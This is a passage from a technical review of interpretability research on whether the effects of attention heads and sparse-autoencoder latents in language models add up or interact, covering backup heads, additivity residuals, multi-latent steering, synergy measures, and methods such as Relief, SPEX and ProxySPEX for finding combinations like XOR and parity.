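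It is less clear how common such backups are. Gong and colleagues compared their score with a direct measure of repair in 12 further tests, covering four kinds of attention head. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the connections that carried the concept of animacy in four models, then searching the remaining connections for backups that could do the same job. The search found almost none, though the paper acknowledges that it could miss a backup spread over too many connections. The search method was also weak at detecting backups, at least in an intact model. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, its AUC for the GPT-2 backups was only 0.58.

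A dormant backup does nothing while the model runs normally, so one-at-a-time methods can leave it out if the aim is to describe the unmodified model. The backup matters when someone removes the components behind an unwanted behaviour, because it can keep the behaviour going.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

Studies can reach opposite conclusions about interactions because they make changes of different sizes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that, for any component,

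noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction is between that component and the rest of the model. In the removal table, input A of the AND has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, so its interaction is 1. For the OR the two effects are 0 and 1, and the interaction is −1. For the sum both effects are 1, and there is no interaction.

They then prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the altered prompt changes the component, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two states. If the original and altered prompts are nearly the same, the first two quantities are small and so is the interaction.

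To see whether interactions matter in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and again by denoising. Without interactions, the two rankings would be identical. On a grammar task where the altered prompt changed one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when the prompt changed more. With the larger change, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task about comparing numbers, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

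Single-component scores may seem reliable only because a researcher compared two very similar prompts. Tests on artificial models can also make these scores seem more reliable than they are. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction between components in 99.

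### Adding up the effects of latents

People usually screen neurons and latents, which are much smaller parts of a model than attention heads. Ma and colleagues tested whether the effects of individual latents add up. On each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active latents at one layer and token. They kept some and removed the others by subtracting the vectors those latents contribute to the activation. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They then let the model continue and recorded one number, such as how strongly it preferred the correct verb form.

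Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so the researchers sampled 384 for each prompt. They fitted two simple models to 256 of these subsets and tested them on the other 128. The first-order model gives each latent a weight and predicts the response by adding a constant to the weights of the latents in the subset. The pairwise model also has a weight for each of the 120 pairs, which it adds when the subset contains both latents. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in the response that a model does not explain.

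Two latents are enough to show the calculation.

| Latents kept | Measured response | Best first-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| Only the first | 2 | 2.25 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 4 | 3.75 |

The latents add 2 and 1 to the response separately, but 4 together. The best first-order model has a constant of −0.25 and weights of 2.5 and 1.5. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the four responses is 2.1875, which makes the first-order SAR 0.0625/2.1875, or about 0.03. A pairwise model with weights of 2 and 1 and a pair weight of 1 fits perfectly, so its SAR is zero.

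On the same scale, the first-order SAR is 1/3 for an AND or an OR of two latents and 1 for an XOR. These values are the shares of variance that do not come from individual latents in the Fourier expansion, where each latent is "kept" or "removed" instead of "true" or "false".

The first-order weights differ from the effects of removing latents one at a time. In the example, the first latent adds 2 without the second and 3 with it, and its weight of 2.5 is the average. Removing each latent from the full set gives drops of 3 and 2, which predict a joint effect of 5, while adding each latent to an empty set predicts 3. Only the weights fitted to all the combinations give the correct total of 4. The gap is worse with an OR, where removing either latent alone has no effect but the fitted weights are 0.5 each. A low SAR therefore means that a sum can summarise how the latents act together, but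 a researcher may need data on combinations to find the right numbers to add.

The main tests used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including name copying, verb agreement, factual recall and the Mary and John task. At the main layer tested in each model, the typical first-order SAR ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across models and behaviours. It was above zero in all 57 settings, which also covered other layers and four smaller models. In control runs where the response was a linear function of the activation, SAR was practically zero, so the positive values are not an artefact of the calculation.

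These residuals are small, which is good evidence for treating latents one by one at those layers. On subsets not used for fitting, the first-order model's predicted order had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the true order. Adding pairs raised it to 0.996. Adding the same number of random triples instead did worse than adding pairs for all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so the gain did not come only from having more weights.

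However, rank correlation measures only whether a model puts the responses in the right order. In the two-latent example, the first-order model orders all four responses correctly even though it gets every value wrong. It would also rank "both" highest if the two latents combined as an AND. Including pairs made more difference to choosing the best subset. On average, the subset that the first-order model ranked highest fell short of the best one by 2.7 percent of the full range of responses, compared with 0.5 percent for the pairwise model.

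To test how much of the additivity is due to the latents themselves, Ma and colleagues used random rotations to replace the 16 contributions with mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same space. The latents always had a lower SAR than the mixtures, but the gap varied widely. For verb agreement in Mistral, the SAR was 0.022 for latents and 0.120 for mixtures, while for comparing numbers it was 0.065 and 0.066. Even the mixtures left only 2 to 18 percent of the variation unexplained, so much of the additivity must come from the rest of the model, which responds almost linearly to changes of this size. Halving the size of each removal lowered the SAR in eight of nine cases, as expected from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' limit.

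Combinations of features appear to matter more in early layers, which is less favorable to a defender. The SAR for name copying in GPT-2 was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 10, and for comparing numbers in Llama it was 0.32 at layer 8. The early values are close to 1/3, the SAR of a pure AND or OR. Part of the decline with depth is unrelated to latents, because a later layer has less computation after it in which effects can interact, and random mixtures showed mostly the same trend.

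In nine comparisons of an early layer with a late one, pairs also explained less of the residual in the early layer (34 to 69 percent) than in the late one (71 to 86 percent). The true shares are probably higher, because fitting 137 weights to 256 samples adds error to the pairwise model. But some of what remains in early layers may well involve three or more latents.

### Steering with several latents

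Interactions were much stronger when the researchers steered a model with combinations of latents. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, whose latents tend to be active when the model answers correctly. They added 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They used half the combinations to fit the statistical models and half to test them.

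| Model of the combined effect | Variation left unexplained | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.64 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.39 | 0.779 |

Adding up separate effects would often be a poor way to choose a combination here. Even with all 120 pairs, more than a third of the variation remained unexplained, though some of that is again fitting error.

The jump from a few percent to 64 percent does not have a single cause, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Removing a latent's contribution takes away something the model computed for that prompt, while steering adds a fixed push regardless of the prompt. The directions also act at different layers, so a push at layer 12 changes the activations that the layer 14 push is added to. Finally, accuracy on a set of questions is a coarser measure than a difference in scores on one prompt, since an answer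 changes only when the leading option does. The result is strong evidence that people who steer with several latents should test combinations, but weaker evidence about how latents interact without steering.

### Effects on the output and information about a label

Selecting latents by the size of their activation leaves some interactions out of the SAR. A weakly active latent is never tested, even if it has a large effect in combination with another. The SAR also excludes interactions between the 16 chosen latents and the rest of the activation. Because the rest never changes, these interactions become part of each chosen latent's individual effect.

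A more basic limitation is that the SAR compares versions of the same prompt, whereas a detector has to tell different prompts apart. In the earlier XOR example, one latent is active on "*a* but not *b*" and the other on "*b* but not *a*". If both push the output in the same direction, the output follows the XOR of the two attributes exactly. But the two latents are never active on the same prompt, so no experiment of this kind would find an interaction between them.

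Latents can also interact strongly when each is enough to detect the concept alone. For example, two latents that both track "soccer player" may act as an OR, so that removing either changes nothing and removing both changes a lot. The low residuals in later layers are therefore useful for explaining a model's output as a sum of effects, but not for predicting whether screening will find the parts of a given concept.

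### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations without choosing a behaviour first. They used a method from neuroscience that measures the synergy between components. They gave language models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had them generate 100 tokens per prompt. At each token, they reduced each attention head's output vector to a single number, its length.

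They then estimated how much information the current values of each pair of heads give about their values at the next token. Their synergy measure counts only information that the heads carry jointly at both tokens, and their redundancy measure counts information that each head carries separately at both. They averaged each measure over all of a head's pairs, ranked the heads on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

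The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. The pattern held in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers measured experts (subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

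Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to the most redundant quarter or to a random set. The researchers also trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model, with five runs per condition. Training the synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half under reinforcement learning, but there was no significant difference under supervised training.

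This is good evidence that the measure picks out important heads, but much weaker evidence that those heads matter because of how they combine. The experiments disabled many heads at once and did not compare the damage with the sum of the damage from disabling each head alone, so heads with large but purely additive effects could have produced the same results. Location may also explain part of the difference, because synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers, where damage may be worse, while random heads come from all layers. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of location.

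Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that vector length is a crude summary of what a head computes, and that they left out the MLP layers, whose neurons could join two attributes into an AND or an XOR. They may therefore have missed many of the combinations that matter for detecting concepts.

Riedl and Rosas add that the results reflect how common synergy is between pairs, not among three or more components. Rosas is also an author of the original study, so this is a clarification rather than outside criticism. A survey of pairs would miss a parity over three fair, independent parts, because every pair has a synergy of zero.

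The amount of synergy also depends on how it is defined. For the earlier conjunction of two fair parts, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.5 bits. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that these are the lowest and highest possible values if no type of information may be negative. The definition in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' paper gives the highest value for this conjunction. The choice of definition may affect the ranking of heads less than the amounts, because the ranking compares synergy with redundancy. In the standard case of two components and one target, a definition that gives more synergy also gives exactly that much more redundancy.

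None of these definitions is enough to predict what removing a component will do. On balanced data, an AND and an OR have the same amounts of synergy and redundancy, because swapping true and false turns one into the other. But when both inputs are present, removing one makes the AND false and leaves the OR true.

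## Finding a combination that nobody has named

A researcher may know which texts belong to a concept without knowing what defines it. For example, they might have a list of prompts that a model answers incorrectly, and suspect that two latents together distinguish those prompts from the rest. If neither latent carries any signal alone, the researcher has to search through combinations of latents.

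### Testing every pair

In an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, a computer can test a set of latents by multiplying their activations and correlating the product with the label. With so many tests, some products will match the label by chance, so the Bonferroni correction sets a stricter significance threshold by dividing the usual 5 percent by the number of tests. The table assumes 6,000 examples, one operation per set for each example, and ten trillion operations a second, which a modern graphics processor can reach.

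| Latents per set | Number of sets | Computing time | Significance threshold | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | negligible | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 |
| 2 | 134 million | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.08 |
| 3 | 733 billion | 7 minutes | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3 quadrillion | 3 weeks | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.11 |
| 5 | 10 quintillion | 190 years | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.12 |

Testing every pair is therefore easy, and the correction makes the right pair only slightly harder to detect. In the earlier example of an XOR whose units had the right sign 90 percent of the time, the product of the right pair had a correlation of 0.64 with the label, far above the 0.08 needed. If the parts are balanced and there is no noise, 33 examples are enough to identify the right pair, and 45 are enough to identify the right triple.

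The harder problem is that latents are rarely active. Two independent latents that each fire on 1 percent of inputs fire together on about one input in 10,000. A dataset of 6,000 examples has a 55 percent chance of containing no such input, in which case no test on that dataset can detect what the two latents do together.

Suppose half of all inputs have the label for unrelated reasons, and every input on which both latents fire has it too. A few joint inputs with the same label are not enough evidence, because many of the other 134 million pairs would show the same pattern by chance. Passing the corrected threshold takes 33 joint inputs, which requires about 330,000 labelled inputs. Screening would need about 22 million, because the chance of a positive label rises only from 50 to 50.5 percent when one of the latents fires. For three latents that matter only together, testing every triple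 would take about 45 million.

Related latents fire together more often than independent ones would, so some pairs are much easier to test. Counting a latent as active if it fires anywhere in a passage also produces more joint cases, but it again risks combining attributes that belong to different people. A researcher could write extra texts that contain both attributes, but only after guessing which two to combine.

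### Greedy selection and decision trees

A greedy search chooses one unit at a time, which avoids testing every set. A decision tree, for example, splits the examples by the unit that best separates the labels, then repeats this within each resulting group.

This procedure fails on a balanced XOR. For the label "exactly one of living and female" in the table of eight people, neither attribute looks useful as a first split, although splitting by one and then the other would classify everybody correctly. With 16,384 balanced units, chance patterns in the sample decide the first split, and the tree picks one of the two relevant units about once in 8,192 tries.

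Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, call this a marginal signal bottleneck. Each part becomes detectable only after the tree has split on the other. They prove that greedy trees overcome this only for rules with a "merged-staircase" structure, meaning that the terms of the rule's Fourier expansion can be ordered so that each adds at most one new part. A conjunction qualifies, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ can come before *x*₁*x*₂. XOR's only term is *x*₁*x*₂, which adds two parts at once, so it lacks this structure.

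For independent, balanced bits, if the rule lacks this structure, the number of examples a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with the number of units. If the rule has this structure and its coefficients don't happen to cancel, the number grows only logarithmically. A tree found by exhaustive search needs only logarithmic growth in both cases, so the data contain enough information, but the greedy search fails to use it. The exponential requirement also applies to random forests, which average many greedy trees.

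A weak signal in the parts helps only partly. For the rule α*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α² as α shrinks, up to the exponential limit. Neural networks may need fewer examples. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Glasgow that a two-layer network can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of units. An MLP probe on all 16,384 latents might therefore find a balanced pair that a tree would miss, though the proof assumes idealised bits and leaves out constants.

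### Comparing near neighbours

Relief, a family of scoring methods common in genetics, can detect parts of an XOR without testing pairs. For each example, it finds the nearest example with the same label and the nearest with the opposite label, measuring distance by the number of units on which two examples differ. A unit loses a point if it differs between same-label neighbours and gains a point if it differs between opposite-label neighbours.

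The example is again "exactly one of living and female", with "soccer player" as an irrelevant third attribute. Person A is a living female soccer player, so her label is negative. Her nearest neighbour with the same label is B, who differs only in not playing soccer, so "soccer player" loses a point. C and E tie as her nearest neighbours with the opposite label. C differs only in "female" and E only in "living", so those attributes gain half a point each. The same happens for all eight people, so the final scores are 4 for "living", 4 for "female" and −8 for "soccer player". *Relief-Based Feature Selection* (2017), a review of these methods, gets the same three scores in an equivalent example.

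This works because near neighbours share most other attributes. If Relief uses every example as a neighbour, the advantage disappears, because each part of an XOR then differs in half of the same-label comparisons and half of the opposite-label ones. *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (2017) reports this failure on a dataset of 200 examples when the method used 100 neighbours of each label.

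Adding irrelevant units has a similar effect, because they increasingly determine which examples are near. Suppose the units are fair bits and "near" means closer than average. With 100 units, each part of the XOR differs in about 41 percent of near same-label pairs and 50 percent of near opposite-label pairs. With 16,384 units, the first figure rises to 49.4 percent, so the gap that Relief depends on almost vanishes. Sparse latents make the problem worse, because in most comparisons neither relevant latent is active.

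In *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 Relief methods on simulated genetic data, mostly with 1,600 examples. Nearly all could find two features that mattered only together, while mutual information did about as badly as a random ranking. With moderately noisy labels, the Relief methods still ranked the features well at 10,000 features. At 20,000, the best method consistently placed both relevant features in the top 10 percent. At 100,000, no method consistently placed both in the top 75 percent.

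These results are encouraging for pairs among 16,384 units, but a computer can already test all such pairs directly. Relief would be more useful if it could narrow the search for larger sets, but it does worse on those. The methods that did best on pairs also use distant examples, for which they reverse the points, and all of these methods failed on three-way XOR. Methods with few neighbours did well on three-way XOR among 100 features, but none reliably found a four-way or five-way XOR, even without noise. Testing every subset of five would have been practical, since 100 features have only about 75 million of them.

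The methods that use distant examples also did no better than chance at finding features that are informative on their own when the total number of features was 10,000 or more. Someone who doesn't know what kind of rule they are looking for would therefore need to run ordinary screening as well.

### How hard is parity in theory?

With exact bits and no noise, linear algebra can find a parity of any length. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if unit *i* belongs to the parity and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the *s*ᵢ, using arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three units and these examples.

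| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | *s*₁ + *s*₃ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and third equations gives *s*₂ = 1. The second equation then gives *s*₃ = 0 and the first gives *s*₁ = 1, so the label is the XOR of units 1 and 2. For 16,384 units, the method needs 16,384 independent equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

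Noise ruins this method because adding equations also adds their errors. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is correct only 50.3 percent of the time, and solving for thousands of unknowns involves much longer sums.

Many other learning methods use only averages over the data, such as the correlation between a label and some function of the units. Theorists call these statistical-query methods, and parity is hard for them even without noise. Over balanced, independent bits, all parities are uncorrelated with one another. Any function's squared correlations with them therefore add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 parities. If a method can measure correlations only to within 0.1, each measurement rules out at most 100 candidates. Checking all triples of 16,384 units would then take more than 7 billion measurements in the worst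 case.

Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, review what theorists know about learning a rule that depends on only *k* of *n* bits. Testing every set of *k* bits takes time that grows roughly as *n*ᵏ. For noise-free labels on balanced, independent bits, the best known algorithm reduces this to about *n*^(0.6*k*). Lower bounds for statistical-query methods and evidence from cryptography suggest that *k* must stay in the exponent. Noisy parity is the standard hard case. These results don't make pairs difficult to find, because the running time becomes prohibitive only as *k* grows.

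Chandrasekaran and Klivans also call the hardness "extremely brittle". If the probability that each bit is 1 shifts from one half by a small random amount, the parts of the rule almost always gain some signal on their own. Brutzkus and Daniely (2019) prove in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* that a greedy tree learner then finds rules with about log *n* parts in polynomial time.

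The theorem covers long parities over nearly balanced parts, but they remain impractical to find because a polynomial number of examples can still be too many. For a five-way parity whose parts each have a rate of 0.45, the mean difference of each part is about 0.0001, and detecting it while screening 16,384 units would take about 2 billion examples. At a rate of 0.3, it would take about 40,000.

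Real activations are also correlated with each other. This can give a hidden part some signal of its own, but it can also make an irrelevant unit correlate with the label because it tends to occur alongside a relevant one. Chandrasekaran and Klivans handle this by measuring each unit's correlation with the label while holding fixed the units it directly depends on. They prove that this works when each unit depends directly on few others, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with that number. To apply the method to latents, researchers would first have to learn which latents depend on which, and then find enough examples of each pattern they hold fixed.

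Activations are continuous, so thresholding them into bits introduces errors, and the linear algebra solution won't work. The hardness results for balanced, independent bits don't carry over directly either, because a model may have a latent for the combination, or correlations may expose the parts. The theory rules out a method that efficiently finds every long parity, but it doesn't establish how often a language model's activations contain a combination that is hard to find.

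### SPEX: choosing what to mask

The search is easier when researchers can choose the inputs instead of relying on existing data. For example, they can find the parts of a noise-free parity by flipping one unit at a time and checking whether the answer changes. They can run a similar experiment on a language model by removing parts of a prompt and recording the output.

SPEX, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, looks for groups of words or sentences that jointly affect a model's output. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" look negative separately but form a positive phrase together. SPEX runs the model on many copies of a text with different words masked, and records one number per copy, such as the score for positive sentiment. It then estimates the Fourier expansion of this number, where each word is either kept or masked. A text of 400 words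 has about 83 billion possible five-word interactions, so SPEX can't estimate them one by one. It assumes that only a few have large coefficients and finds them as follows:

1. It chooses a structured set of 256 masks, whose outputs sort all the coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the measurements after switching certain words from kept to masked, or the reverse, in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the switched words. For the pair "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone reverses the sign, while switching both words leaves it unchanged.
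3. It reads the words in the interaction from the pattern of signs. An error-correcting code from digital communications determines which words to switch, so the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The code also tolerates some wrong signs.
4. It subtracts the interactions it has found from the sums, which can reveal others that shared a sum with them, and repeats the process.

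With the researchers' usual settings, SPEX needs about 35,000 runs of the model for a text of 216 to 466 words. The code works best for interactions of up to about five words. SPEX doesn't require the smaller subsets of an interaction to have effects of their own, so it could in principle find a pure parity.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered expansion predicted the output for new random masks. The table compares the share of variation it explained with the share explained by LIME, a popular method that adds up separate effects. The sentiment classifier was DistilBERT, a small model, and the question-answering model was Llama-3.2-3B. DROP questions involve counting or arithmetic, and HotpotQA questions involve combining facts from several articles.

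| Task | Length | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film review sentiment | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly matter, most of all in the short question-answering texts. On the long texts, SPEX is only modestly better than adding up separate effects, and it leaves between a quarter and a half of the variation unexplained. The rest could be many small interactions, or larger ones that SPEX failed to decode.

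SPEX can also find a combination that nobody has suggested. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to use fewer runs by relying on a pattern they had noticed in SPEX's results, which they call hierarchy. Large interactions tended to come with large effects from their subsets. For example, a three-word interaction would usually come with effects from some of its pairs and single words.

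ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask. In boosting, each new small tree corrects the errors of those before it. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and the method keeps the largest, usually about 200. Butler and colleagues report that it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, and that it predicted outputs 15 to 25 percent better than an additive model across four datasets.

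To measure hierarchy, they took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until it explained more than 90 percent of the variation. They then took the *k* largest coefficients and calculated three rates:

- The direct subset rate removes one member at a time from each interaction and measures how often the smaller set is also among the *k* largest. It was always above 80 percent.
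- The staircase rate is the share of interactions that one can build up a member at a time, with every intermediate set among the *k* largest. It was nearly 100 percent.
- The strong hierarchy rate is the share of interactions whose subsets are all among the *k* largest. It fell as *k* grew.

### Could these tests have found a purely joint effect?

If hierarchy held everywhere, effects that appear only when several parts combine would be rare, and greedy methods would usually find the parts. The direct subset rate is weak evidence for hierarchy because it also counts single words. A single word's only smaller subset is the empty set, which corresponds to the constant term, and that term is nearly always among the largest coefficients. If the ten largest coefficients are the constant, eight single words, and one pair whose members have no separate effects, the rate is 90 percent even though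 the only interaction on the list violates hierarchy.

The staircase rate is better evidence. It counts single words too, but a value near 100 percent means that few, if any, of the largest coefficients belong to purely joint pairs. SPEX could have found such pairs, so their absence is informative. But part of an interaction can still be invisible on its own when the staircase rate is high. For example, "not" alone might have no effect on a sentiment score, even though "good" raises the score by 1 and "not good" lowers it by 1.

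| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only "not" | 0 |
| Only "good" | 1 |
| Both | −1 |

"Good" has no effect when averaged over whether "not" is present, so its coefficient is zero. "Not" and the pair have coefficients of equal size. The pair therefore counts as a staircase because it can be built up from "not", even though screening would miss "good". This exception would show up in the strong hierarchy rate, which is the rate that fell as the list grew.

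The high rates may also partly reflect masking. A conjunction of two words has equally large coefficients for each word and for the pair, so a model that often required two words together would still score highly. Masking can remove "good" but can't replace it with "bad" or change the present tense to the past, and the earlier example of out-of-date biographies depends on such a contrast. Masking therefore doesn't test whether the model's response to one alternative reverses when the other attribute changes.

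The samples were also likely to show hierarchy. Butler and colleagues measured the rates on a small sentiment classifier and an image-text model, where SPEX explained nearly all the variation. They did not report rates for DROP or HotpotQA, where SPEX explained much less of the variation on long texts and more exceptions might remain. The evidence supports hierarchy among the large effects of words and image patches on the first two tasks, but it is too narrow to show that purely joint concepts are rare in language models generally.

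ProxySPEX's success adds little evidence about whether real models have interactions without smaller effects, because its trees are poor at finding them. The trees performed badly in a simulation whose outputs came from ten random five-part interactions with no smaller effects. If a real model had such interactions, ProxySPEX would probably leave their effects unexplained.

### Searching inside the model

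Nearly all of these experiments masked inputs, but Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of three layers (early, middle and late), with 96 heads per group. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep.

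On the remaining 111 questions, the model was more accurate with these heads than with heads chosen by an additive model or with the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted effect in the late layers. This is good evidence that the method can find useful combinations of internal components. It doesn't show how often such combinations lack hierarchy, because the method relied on the same trees.

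The method could also search latents. If 64 latents are active at a token, the search would use up to about 3,000 masks, based on what Butler and colleagues used for inputs of that size, which is feasible for a small model. But, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments, switching off active latents reveals only combinations that occur together on that prompt. To find an XOR whose latents are never active together, a researcher would also have to compare different prompts or switch inactive latents on. Switching latents on could put the model into states that it never reaches on real text.
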